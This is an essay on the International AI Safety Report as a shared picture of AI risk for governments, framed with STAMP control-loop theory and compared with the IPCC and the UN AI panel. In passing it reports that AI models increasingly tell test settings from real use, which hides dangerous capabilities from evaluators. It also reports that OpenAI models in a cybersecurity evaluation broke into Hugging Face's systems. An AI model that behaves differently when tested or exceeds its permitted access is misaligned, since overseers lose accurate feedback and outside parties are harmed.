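# The International AI Safety Report as a common picture of AI risk for governments

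## What the Report is, and what it means to treat it as a process model

The International AI Safety Report is a series of expert assessments of general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Its full editions cover what these systems can do, what risks they bring and how people can manage those risks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner, chairs the work. An independent team writes the text, and government-nominated experts comment on it. The Report is intended for the ministers and officials who decide what to do about AI, but it makes no policy recommendations.

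### The mandate and the editions

The Report began at the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then the UK's prime minister, had proposed a global expert panel the week before, as he recalled in the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement from the last day of the summit, sets out the terms. The European Union and twenty-nine countries, including the United States and China, agreed to support an independent report on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. The UK commissioned Bengio to chair it. He and his writers were to summarise existing research rather than produce their own, make no recommendations on policy or regulation, and publish before the next summit.

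A secretariat in the UK's AI Security Institute (until early 2025 the AI Safety Institute) handles the administration, together with staff at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. The secretariat convenes the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by governments and international organisations, and collates its comments. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the Chair has the final say on the report's scope, writers and wording. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), its release page for the first full edition, the UK will provide the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term one.

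Five publications have come out of this arrangement:

- May 2024: the interim report. Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) was the work of 75 experts over about six months, and he presented it for the AI Seoul Summit.
- January 2025: the first full edition. In Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), 96 experts took up three questions: what general-purpose AI can do, what risks come with it, and what techniques exist against those risks.
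- October 2025: the first Key Update, a short report between full editions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the *International AI Safety Report*'s First Key Update, covered the "reasoning" models of that year, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, and what these models meant for biological, cyber and oversight risks.
- November 2025: the second Key Update. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the *International AI Safety Report*'s Second Key Update, turned to technical safeguards and to the ways in which companies and governments manage risk.
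- February 2026: the second full edition. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the subject to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities; the United States is missing from their list of the countries that nominated panel members.

The Key Updates were not planned at Bletchley. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl give the reason for them in the title of an opinion piece, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

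Sunak told the summit that his idea came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and the UK government again pointed to the IPCC's practice when it announced the Report's guiding principles in February 2024. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. Volunteer scientists write its reports by assessing existing research on climate change, its effects and possible responses, and member governments approve each summary for policymakers line by line. Like the IPCC, the Report relies on existing research and does not give policy advice. But the IPCC is a standing body that nearly every state belongs to, while the Report is a commissioned work with a secretariat inside one government's institute and a Chair who has the final say.

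### The control loop

A government cannot watch a company train a model, so it acts on whatever picture of AI development it has put together. If that picture is wrong, a sensible decision can do harm. Engineers who study accidents know this problem well, and one of their theories has terms for it.

Nancy Leveson proposed an accident model based on systems theory in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* and developed it in the book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). The model is called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Older models explain an accident as a chain of failures: moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes, and the tank bursts under pressure. In a handbook for engineers, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe safety under STAMP as a problem of control. Making each part reliable is not enough, because parts can interact badly even when they all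 meet their specifications. Somebody or something has to keep the whole system within limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft or a maximum safe pressure in a deep-water well.

Air traffic control, one of the handbook's examples, shows how the loop works. The controller is responsible for keeping aircraft apart. She issues a control action, such as an instruction to descend, to change the controlled process, which is the traffic in her sector. Radar returns and the pilots' replies are her feedback. She uses them to update her process model, which is her working picture of where each aircraft is, how it is moving and how it will respond to an instruction. She bases her next instruction on this model, so the loop stays safe only while the model matches the actual traffic closely enough.

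Leveson and Thomas use the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, to show what happens when a process model stops matching the actual process. The lander had to slow itself with descent engines and shut them down the moment it touched the ground. Sensitive sensors on the legs were to signal the touchdown, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded, high above the surface. Engineers could have expected this, but the software requirements did not mention it, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that stage. The software engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor, so it registered the false signals as a landing and cut the engines while the spacecraft was still 40 metres up.

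No part of the lander broke. The sensors were as sensitive as their designers had made them, the engines carried out the command, and the command would have been correct if the lander had been on the ground. The error was a single entry in the controller's process model, which recorded that the lander had landed when it had not, so a more reliable engine would not have helped.

From the loop one can read off four conditions that any controller has to meet:

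1. It needs a goal, such as a limit that the process must not cross.
2. It needs the power to act on the process.
3. It needs a model of the process.
4. It needs a way to observe the process, so that the model can follow events.

The lander's software had a goal, sensors and all the power it needed to act. It was dangerous because it could cut the engines but lacked a sound model of the process. A controller with an excellent model also needs some means of acting on the process, or it can only monitor it.

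### Governments in the loop

Leveson and Thomas interpret control broadly, counting government regulation, courts, insurance and culture among the ways a society keeps a system safe. A government can therefore reasonably be treated as a controller, like the air traffic controller. For AI, the controllers are mainly national governments and their regulators. The controlled process is the development and deployment of frontier AI, which is run by developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A control action is any step that changes what these developers do, such as a law, a licence condition, an order, or a decision to fund or stop funding.

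Governments get feedback by several routes. Developers publish test results and safety frameworks, which set out how they plan to manage risk as their models improve. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. State testing bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run their own tests on models. Governments also learn from incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a repository for AI models. By September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had put a report before the UN General Assembly that discussed the breach at length, as Hindustan Times reported in *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. This UN Panel is also a feedback channel, and its leadership overlaps with the Report's. L'Express, in *Rapport de l'ONU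 sur l'IA*, describes a group of 40 members with Bengio as a co-chair, a mandate for an annual report, and a first report dated 1 July 2026.

Among these routes, the Report is unusual because it relies entirely on second-hand information. It sorts what laboratories, academics, companies and institutes have already published, assesses its quality and summarizes it. A ministry that reads the Report gets far more information than it could collect alone, but gets it later than a ministry with its own testers would.

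Strictly speaking, the Report is a feedback channel. The process model is the picture inside a government, in its officials' minds and in the assumptions behind its draft laws, and the Report's content becomes part of that picture only when somebody there uses it. But the Report offers something close to a ready-made model. A controller has to know the present state of the process, how the process changes, and how it responds to action. The 2026 edition covers the first two in its sections on current capabilities and on capabilities by 2030. Its long chapter on risk management fits the third less well. Much of it deals with how AI models respond to technical safeguards, whereas governments mostly act on companies, and how a company reacts to a law is a separate question. In the interim report, Bengio expressly left aside how regulation might affect the speed of development and deployment.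 A government has to look elsewhere for part of what it needs to know about the effects of its own actions.

Treating the Report as a process model is an analytic lens. Bengio and his colleagues present it as a synthesis of evidence for policymakers and do not discuss control loops. Their second Key Update borrows a different picture from safety engineering, showing AI safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, where one layer stops what gets through the holes in another. Leveson and Thomas class this picture with the chain-of-failures models that STAMP is meant to go beyond. It is compatible with STAMP, which includes failing barriers as one cause of accidents among others. But the Swiss cheese diagram does not represent a person who chooses safeguards on the basis of a mistaken belief.

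The analogy with air traffic control is imperfect. Pilots want their aircraft to be kept apart, whereas an AI developer has commercial aims, argues with its regulator and reads the same Report. Developers also comment on the Report before it is published, which aircraft cannot do with radar readings. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are all listed among the industry reviewers of the 2026 edition, though the writers decide which comments to accept. Control loops can also sit inside one another. A developer controls its own models, with its own tests for feedback and its own mistaken beliefs, and these affect what it tells a government.

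Researchers have already applied Leveson's methods to AI, mostly at the level of a company or a product. They usually use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a hazard analysis method based on STAMP. An analyst names the losses to prevent, draws the control loops, looks for control actions that could lead to those losses, and works out why a controller might issue them. Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm*, asked 30 industry practitioners for their first reactions to STPA and an older method. They concluded that both could give structure to the assessment of social and ethical risks, but that the pace of the machine-learning industry would make them hard to adopt. Simon Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to a published safety argument about controlling an AI system and found causes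 of harm that less structured analysis may miss. Both researchers have since contributed to the Report, Rismani as a core writer of the 2026 edition and Mylius as an informal reviewer. Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA has found all the scenarios that traditional methods found and many more, but they developed STPA, so the claim needs independent confirmation.

### What governments know about one another

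Unlike an airspace sector, which has one controller at a time, frontier AI has many governments acting as controllers, each with authority over some of the companies. What one government can usefully do often depends on what the others will do. So what each government believes about the others' pictures of AI risk matters as much as whether its own picture is sound.

Suppose two governments, both home to large AI developers, would each accept a costly rule, such as compulsory testing before release, if the other adopted it too. At first, each relies on its own agencies to estimate the risk, and neither can tell whether the two estimates agree.

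Two governments could read the same findings and privately conclude that the risk is serious. They would then hold the same model, but each may still suspect that the other thinks the risk is exaggerated and won't regulate. Each would then expect a rule at home only to hand business to foreign competitors. Both would hold back because neither knows that they agree.

The situation changes once each government knows that the other has reached the same conclusion, and each knows that the other knows this. Game theorists call something common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Neither government then has to fear that the other has misread the danger. Each may still fear that the other will cheat, and no assessment can solve that problem.

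Even good private briefings can give thirty governments the same beliefs without making those beliefs common knowledge. A public text is better at creating common knowledge, especially if experts from those thirty countries have reviewed it and governments receive it at a summit, where each can see the others receive it. This is the best argument for one shared Report over thirty national ones, even if the national ones were just as accurate.

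That argument has a gap, though, because each government knows that the others have received the Report but not whether they believe it. Every edition carries a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that have supported it. The experts whom governments nominate give technical feedback, which does not bind those governments to anything. The IPCC's line-by-line approval is slow and often painful, but it puts each member government on record, with the other members present, as having accepted the sentences in the summary.

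### How a process model goes wrong

A process model can fail in at least five ways. The accidents Leveson and Thomas describe illustrate most of them, and all five have counterparts in what governments believe about AI.

- A variable is missing. A Navy pilot carried out a planned test by firing a dummy missile at the aircraft in front of him. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed, and it launched a live one. The pilot was not mistaken about the rule for substitution; his picture had no entry for it. An assessment that leaves out a whole type of risk creates the same gap in the picture of a government that relies on it.
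- A value is false. The lander's "landed" is the plain case. For AI, tests are a likely source of such errors. Bengio and colleagues warn in the 2026 edition that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so that a dangerous capability could escape notice before release. A regulator would then read "safe" off an instrument that was working as its makers intended.
- A value is stale: it was right when somebody measured it. The writers of the first full edition finished on 5 December 2024. Before it appeared in January, OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3, that were well above those of any earlier model on several of the hardest tests, and Bengio added a note asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the writing stopped.
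- A value arrives and the controller disbelieves it. The finding may be correct and current, and a minister may still set it aside, because he distrusts the people behind it, because his own advisers tell him something else, or because believing it would be expensive. More data through the same channel will not help much here.
- Two controllers hold models that conflict. In 2012 a Tupolev airliner landed in Moscow with a soft touchdown in a crosswind, and the switches that register weight on the wheels did not trip. For the software the aircraft was still in the air, so it kept the thrust reversers locked. The pilots knew that they were on the ground and assumed that the reversers would deploy as they always did. They called for high engine power to stop sooner, and the engines drove the aircraft forward until it hit a highway embankment. Each command made sense on the model behind it. Two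 governments can do the same with AI, if one restrains its developers because it expects dangerous capabilities within a year or two while the other, expecting nothing of the kind, pays its own developers to go faster.

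## Setting the mandate and scope

Whoever commissions an assessment decides which questions the writers answer and for whom. A government's picture of AI can therefore lack an important factor because nobody asked about it, and good evidence collected later won't make up for a question left out of the mandate.

The 2026 edition answers three questions, one per chapter. In the first chapter, Bengio and colleagues describe what general-purpose AI can do today and how that might change by 2030. The second covers eight risks in three groups. The risks from malicious use are criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. The risks from malfunctions are unreliability and loss of control. The systemic risks, which result from the spread of AI through society, are disruption of the labour market and damage to human autonomy. The last chapter covers why these risks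 are hard to manage, what companies do about them, how well technical safeguards work, what changes when anyone can download a model's weights (the numbers that make it run), and how societies can withstand the harm that isn't prevented.

Each section of the International AI Safety Report identifies gaps in the evidence and the difficulties they create for policymakers. Every country gets the same text, but the report warns that risks may vary from place to place, depending on how widely people use AI and on local infrastructure and institutions. A regulator in Kenya, for example, still has to work out how the findings apply there.

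### The narrowing to "emerging risks"

The 2025 edition addressed nearly the same three questions but covered a wider range of risks. It had separate sections on bias, environmental harm, privacy and copyright, which together took up about thirty pages. The 2026 edition has no section on any of the four. It is limited to "emerging risks" at the frontier, some of which already cause documented harm, while others are uncertain but could be severe.

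In his foreword, Bengio gives two reasons for the narrower scope. Uncertainty is high at the frontier, so careful analysis is most useful there, and a narrower report complements other efforts, such as the UN Panel with its wider remit. The introduction connects the first reason to what the Report calls the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act early on thin evidence may lock in measures that don't work, while those who wait for proof may leave people exposed. This dilemma is worst where the science is thinnest, which is where the Report focuses. The Report also cites the statement in the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the 2023 summit, that particular safety risks arise at the frontier. But the Declaration also recognised broader effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, so it is consistent with either scope.

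*How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an autumn 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests that regional legal systems might deal better with copyright in training data than an international effort would. That seems right because copyright law differs between jurisdictions, but the argument is much less persuasive for bias or electricity use.

The main problem with "emerging" is that it's unclear which risks it covers. The first risk section of the 2026 edition covers voice-cloning scams and fake sexual images, and Bengio and colleagues stress that many of the tools are cheap or free and need no expertise. An app that undresses people in photographs is hardly frontier AI. These risks could still belong in the report because frontier progress makes fakes more convincing, and the report cites a study in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the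 real speaker 80% of the time. But the same reasoning would cover environmental risks, since frontier progress also increases electricity use, and the report dropped its environmental section.

The International AI Safety Report still covers electricity, but as a possible limit on AI progress. Its chapter on capabilities estimates that the largest training runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts. A minister who wants to know how this would affect national emissions has to look elsewhere. The report also no longer has a privacy section and mentions privacy only briefly. It notes that one way to detect AI-generated content, keeping logs of what AI systems produce and comparing suspicious material with them, raises privacy concerns. A regulator considering whether to require such logs would need the fuller discussion of privacy that was removed.

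Market concentration lost its own section too, although the footnote on the narrower scope doesn't mention it. The chapter on risk management still covers part of the subject, the danger that a flaw in one widely used model spreads to every sector that relies on it. In Transformer's interview for the 2026 launch, *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio worried that AI could help create or preserve monopolies and help politicians tighten their hold on power. He said that such issues get less attention than they deserve.

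The narrower scope still seems reasonable for a regulator that oversees frontier developers, because the Report can treat fewer subjects more thoroughly. But it serves a ministry badly if the ministry takes the Report as a complete list of what can go wrong with AI, since a risk left out may still be serious. The Report cautions that its chapter on risks is not exhaustive and that including a risk does not mean it is likely or severe.

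### Earlier designs for the mandate

The narrower scope brings the Report closer to a plan that predates it. In late October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) called for a new organisation inspired by the IPCC. The seven signatories included Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the heads of two AI companies, Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection AI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The panel would assess what AI could do, how fast it was improving, and which safety and security risks followed. It would leave all other issues to other forums and have no power to regulate.

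So far this is close to the mandate Bengio received, but the proposed panel would also have done things that his writers don't do. It was to help produce agreed measures of AI progress where they were missing, and to respect companies' intellectual property so that they would feel comfortable sharing detailed information with it. It was also to track policy solutions as well as technical ones, though it would begin as a pure fact-finding exercise.

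Access to company information would matter most to a regulator, since outsiders know least about unreleased models. But a panel that holds trade secrets often cannot publish the evidence behind its conclusions. A sceptical government would then have to take the conclusions on trust, and each government would learn less from the shared text about what the others know. The companies would also decide what to hand over, and two of the signatories ran such companies. Suleyman and colleagues list credibility, long-term funding and broad international support among the matters for further discussion.

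*How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* describes a later proposal from the Carnegie Endowment think tank and the Oxford AI Governance Initiative to divide the work between two bodies. The UN would bring governments together on the broad policy questions, which takes time. Another organisation would assess the extreme risks of powerful AI, publish more often, and pass its findings to the UN. The possible hosts for this second assessment were the OECD, a network of national AI safety institutes, and the International Science Council, with no obvious choice among them.

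The reason for having two bodies was speed. By the article's count, setting up the IPCC took almost ten years and its first report took two more, while some people in the AI industry were predicting human-level AI within three years. The Report and the UN Panel now look much like those two bodies, although the Report did not take on the narrower role until its 2026 edition.

### What a regulator needs to know

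The control loop implies that a national regulator about to act on a frontier developer needs to know at least six things. Four describe the present state of the process: how capable the best models are, including unreleased ones; how well safeguards work; who has access to the models; and what incidents have occurred. The other two are how fast all this is changing and roughly what each available measure would achieve. The table compares this list with the 2026 edition.

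| What the regulator needs | Coverage | What the 2026 edition offers | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of the best models, including unreleased ones | Partly covered | Test results, strengths and known weaknesses, mostly of released models | How far companies' internal models are ahead |
| State of safeguards | Covered | Seventeen kinds of technical safeguard with their limits; twelve companies' safety frameworks side by side | Whether companies keep to their frameworks |
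| Who has access | Partly covered | Seven levels of access, from fully closed to fully open; the lead of closed models over open-weight ones | Which customers, agencies and employees can use restricted models |
| Incidents | Partly covered | Documented cases, and counts from public databases | How common most harms are |
| Speed of change | Covered | Growth rates for computing power, training cost and task length; four scenarios for 2030 | Which scenario is most likely |
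| Likely effect of each available measure | Partly covered for technical measures, largely absent for government measures | Study results for some safeguards and labels | How companies respond to laws, licences and penalties |

The Report is most useful to the regulator on the pace of AI progress. Bengio and colleagues report that the computing power behind the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and they describe four scenarios to 2030, developed with the OECD, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The account of safeguards is nearly as useful because it lists each technique with its known weaknesses. Content filters, for example, are very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them.

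The International AI Safety Report's description of current AI is weakest on unreleased models. The report states that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use, and it mentions an experimental OpenAI model that solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level in 2025. Its chapters on capabilities and risk management don't estimate how far ahead such systems are. A wider mandate would not help much, because the subject is already within scope. The report relies on what companies publish, and they publish little about models they use only internally.

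The report's information about access is similarly partial. A regulator can learn from the 2026 edition that leading closed models are less than a year ahead of open-weight ones on prominent tests, and that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025. These findings help the regulator estimate how long a dangerous capability might stay with a few companies. The report doesn't identify who within those companies has access to it, or which outside customers get a restricted model first.

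Incidents often go unreported because victims of fraud or abuse keep quiet out of embarrassment or fear of further harm. The International AI Safety Report uses the OECD's incident database to show that reports of harmful AI-generated content have risen since 2021, but it can't calculate from them how often such harm occurs.

### The rule against recommendations

The last row of the table is the weakest, perhaps because of the rule against policy recommendations. In the 2026 chapter on risk management, Bengio and colleagues say they describe current approaches only to inform. The IPCC's version of the rule is usually put as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive".

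The rule helps keep governments on board. A government that wants strict AI laws and one that wants hardly any can support the same text, because it neither commits them to a policy nor criticizes their positions. According to the conclusion of the 2026 edition, policymakers can act on their own communities' values and needs while working from a common scientific foundation. The rule also protects the findings. If the Report called for licensing, a minister who opposed licensing would have a motive to dispute the evidence as well. Besides, how much delay a society should accept in exchange for safety is partly a question of values, on which computer scientists have no special authority.

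Bengio keeps the two roles apart in public. He told Transformer that AI is advancing faster than the means of managing its risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". Speaking as a researcher and not as Chair, he added that an international agreement would be in countries' rational interest. But the rule alone is not enough to keep a coalition together. The United States nominated a panel member for the 2025 edition but is missing from the 2026 list, although the rule had not changed.

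The case against the rule is that the controller in a control loop has to know how the process will respond to its actions. A government considering a licence requirement, for example, needs to know whether it would slow developers down, drive them abroad, or only change their paperwork. The 2026 edition describes the EU's AI Act, South Korea's framework law on AI, and a Californian law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, but says it is too early to assess their effects in detail. It also lists tax credits, public procurement, liability and insurance as ways to encourage investment in resilience, without estimating what any of these would achieve. This gives governments little help in choosing among these tools.

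The material on managing risks fills part of the gap. The International AI Safety Report cites a study in which warning labels on AI-generated videos raised viewers' success at spotting them from 10.7% to 21.6%, which is useful to know before a parliament makes such labels compulsory. It also reports that removing harmful examples from training data can protect an open-weight model against malicious retraining ten times more effectively than defences added later. Another study it cites found that developers had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

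The International AI Safety Report directly assesses one regulatory tool. Some current rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. These thresholds may become less effective, because developers can now also improve a model's results by letting it use more computing power while it answers. A controller needs this kind of finding about how a measure will behave, and the report gives it without advising whether to adopt or drop the measure.

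The rule allows the Report to say more about government measures than it does. The IPCC's 2022 report on mitigation assessed how carbon pricing had worked where governments had tried it, and the IPCC did not consider this prescriptive. The Report's thin treatment of government measures probably has more to do with how new AI laws are, since there are few results to summarise. Caution may also play a part, but the Report is not always cautious. Its section on open-weight models states that developers "should not release models without evaluating risks". This is a recommendation by any ordinary reading, even if it is addressed to companies rather than governments.

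The shortage of results should ease. The International AI Safety Report expected the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits its signatories to track and report serious incidents, to be fully enforced in mid-2026. A later edition could then report whether developers complied, reported more incidents or released models more slowly, without making recommendations.

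## Choosing authors, reviewers and government backers

Ministers cannot check most of the findings in an AI assessment themselves, so they may judge it by who wrote it, who reviewed the drafts and whether their own government had a say. If they distrust those people, they may disregard even a correct finding. The organisers therefore have to get the science right and also produce a text that governments with very different interests will believe.

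### The Report's procedure

The UK government picked Bengio as Chair, and the rules it published in February 2024 contain no procedure for choosing a successor. The Chair appoints the writers, while the secretariat handles recruitment and advises him on the mix. The 2026 edition lists 33 writers, including two lead writers and three chapter leads. Most work at universities, think tanks and research organisations, and none names an AI developer as an employer.

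The Chair also appoints senior advisers, of whom there were 24 in 2026. The rules ask for experts with a breadth of views, which makes the report harder to dismiss as one camp's opinion, though it also makes the team harder to run. The 2026 advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who has argued, together with Sayash Kapoor, one of the report's writers, that AI is a normal technology whose effects will take decades to spread.

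Outside specialists review early drafts, and the writers then send a consolidated draft to the senior advisers, the Expert Advisory Panel, companies and civil-society groups. Eighteen companies and about thirty civil-society organisations reviewed the 2026 edition. The companies include most of the leading American developers but no Chinese ones, although China nominated a panel member and two of the senior advisers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Five of the civil-society reviewers also had someone on the writing team: the Carnegie Endowment, the Centre for the Governance of AI, SaferAI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Alan Turing Institute. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it makes the review a little less external than it looks.

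Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel, which advises Bengio and colleagues. The countries invited to Bletchley each nominate one member, and so do the UN, the EU and the OECD. The July 2025 membership list includes ministry officials, government science advisers, professors and a few executives, such as Japan's member, the chief technology officer of Sony. The panel has to meet at least twice per report, with the Chair presiding. Members give only technical feedback on the report, and they also share and promote its findings in their own countries. This second task may matter more than the feedback, since members who have worked through the drafts can explain them to ministers.

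When panel members disagree about the content, the Chair and the secretariat try to bring them to consensus, and if that fails, the Chair decides. Members then see a near-final version and can have their differing views noted in a footnote or an appendix. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes a brief dissent of this kind in the interim report, where Ireland's representative worried that the general tone was too negative.

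It is less clear which rules govern the later editions. The 2024 rules cover only the two versions of the first report and call for a review before any further ones. The UK government's page about the panel advising Bengio and colleagues still offers those rules, and the only change it logs is a new member list in July 2025. According to the 2026 edition, the writing team jointly has "full discretion" over the content and the Chair has ultimate responsibility, whereas under the 2024 rules the Chair alone settles the wording. The difference may never matter, but a government that wants to contest a sentence should be able to find out who decides.

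Accounts also differ on who set the rules. According to the release page for the 2025 edition by Bengio and colleagues, the Chair and the panel agreed on them. Pouget and colleagues write that the UK government established them unilaterally. Both could be true if the panel accepted a British draft. The UK is also closely involved in the daily work. Nine of the fourteen secretariat staff named in 2026 belong to its AI Security Institute, and the other five belong to Mila, which Bengio founded. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat coordinates the edits that follow the panel's comments. There is no public sign that its staff have slanted the text, but officials in countries such as China or Brazil have to take that on trust.

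### Line-by-line approval at the IPCC

The IPCC involves governments in nearly every step. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and a bureau elected by governments chooses among the nominees. Experts review the first draft of a report, experts and governments review the second, and governments comment again on the final draft of the summary for policymakers. The authors have to answer every comment, and the IPCC publishes the comments and answers. Its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change received more than 78,000 comments.

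Delegates then meet for a week or more and go through the summary sentence by sentence, with authors in the room. They work by consensus, so one determined delegation can hold up a sentence. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts the underlying chapters. Governments accept those chapters as a whole, without editing them line by line. Pouget and colleagues count 195 governments and estimate that the whole cycle takes five to seven years.

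The best-known case of lost text comes from the April 2014 session in Berlin on the report about reducing emissions. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped to lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter afterwards that delegates would accept only sentences that made no government uncomfortable. He wrote that almost three-quarters of the summary's text on his subject was removed. The summary also lost figures that grouped countries' emissions by income level. The chapters kept the material, but ministers mostly read summaries.

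Katharine Mach and colleagues compared successive drafts of IPCC summaries in a 2016 article in *Science Advances* and found that government review and approval generally added more text than they removed. Pouget and colleagues mention that critics also accuse the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise.

The Berlin cuts still show a risk of having governments approve a text on AI. They removed material on how states had cooperated and how much each country emitted, the two subjects that bear most directly on who should do what. A government relying on the summary would have good figures for temperature and sea level but gaps in the information about its own actions. In an AI report, governments would probably press for similar cuts to comparisons of national laws, or to estimates of how far one country's developers lag behind another's.

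In return, approval gives the findings political weight because it puts governments on record. Pouget and colleagues credit this with carrying IPCC findings directly into national and international policy. Approval also makes the text harder to disown, though some governments have still done so. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the UN climate talks in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the same report. In January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC.

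### The United States and the 2026 edition

The Report requires much less of the governments that back it. It has no approval session, and the 2024 rules include no step at which a government signs anything. A government backs an edition by providing a nominee and allowing its name to be used, and under the disclaimer it need not agree with any of the contents. The United States withdrew this support in 2026.

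The United States was one of thirty countries that nominated a panel member for the first full edition, according to Bengio and colleagues. In July 2025 the panel list still named Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the US Department of Commerce. American officials commented on drafts of the second edition but declined to back the final version, as Bengio confirmed when it came out in February 2026. The panel list in that edition has twenty-nine countries, including China, and is the same as the July list except that it leaves out the United States.

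Nobody has given a public reason, and the Department of Commerce did not answer a request for comment. The administration may have objected to something in the text, or it may have been withdrawing from international arrangements in general, since it left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the same winter. The second explanation looks more likely, given what the American delegate told the UN General Assembly that February about a quite different AI body. This is a guess, though, and other governments also have to guess at the reason.

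Bengio thinks the Report does not depend on American support, though he would prefer the widest possible consensus. He is right about the contents, because the writers relied on the same literature as before, many of them work at American universities, and American developers reviewed the draft. American officials can also download the finished Report.

The American departure damages the Report as a picture that governments know they share. Most of the AI development it describes takes place under American jurisdiction. According to The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*, the UN Panel counted 59 notable AI models from institutions based in the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else. Three-quarters of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters was also in the United States. The only government that has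 dropped out therefore has the most power to act on that development. If China were weighing a burdensome restriction on its own developers, it would want to know whether Washington saw the same danger. In 2025 it could at least point to an American name on the same document. Since 2026 it can point only to American comments on a draft, which show that somebody in Washington read the draft but not that Washington agrees with it.

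Losing American backing leaves the other governments worse off, though the loss is limited because that backing never proved that the American government believed the findings. The other governments also cannot tell whether the United States now has a different view of AI risk or has the same view and prefers not to say so.

### The UN Panel

Almost every country helped create a second assessment, through the UN. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up the UN Panel on 26 August 2025, without a vote. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not as government representatives. Their annual summary of existing research must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and they can add shorter briefs on particular themes. They may not cover military AI. One co-chair must come from a developed country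 and the other from a developing country, and the co-chairs report to the General Assembly up to twice a year. The Assembly may reconsider these arrangements in 2027.

Governments have less say over the members than one would expect in a UN body. The Secretary-General issues an open call and draws up a list of 40, giving "due consideration" to governments' nominees. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The General Assembly then appoints the people on the list. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres said that three UN bodies had independently reviewed more than 2,600 candidates.

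The appointment of the UN's AI panel on 12 February 2026 was meant to be routine, but the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Inquirer also quotes her as saying that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and reports that she criticised the selection as not transparent. The Republic reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

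The complaint about authority is hard to reconcile with the resolution, which allows the UN Panel only to summarise research. The complaint about selection is stronger. The criteria were public, but the UN's own offices narrowed 2,600 candidates to 40 internally. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained solely because of the Russian nominee, a manager at a large state-owned bank. The British delegate voted yes and asked the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish what they decided.

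At the IPCC, a plenary of member governments sets the rules. Governments could not agree on detailed principles for the UN Panel and settled for a vague text, Oweke explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, so its co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write the rules themselves and then apply them. Developing countries had wanted a formal way for governments to guide the panel, but richer countries opposed this. Oweke was a party to that dispute as a negotiator for the developing countries' bloc.

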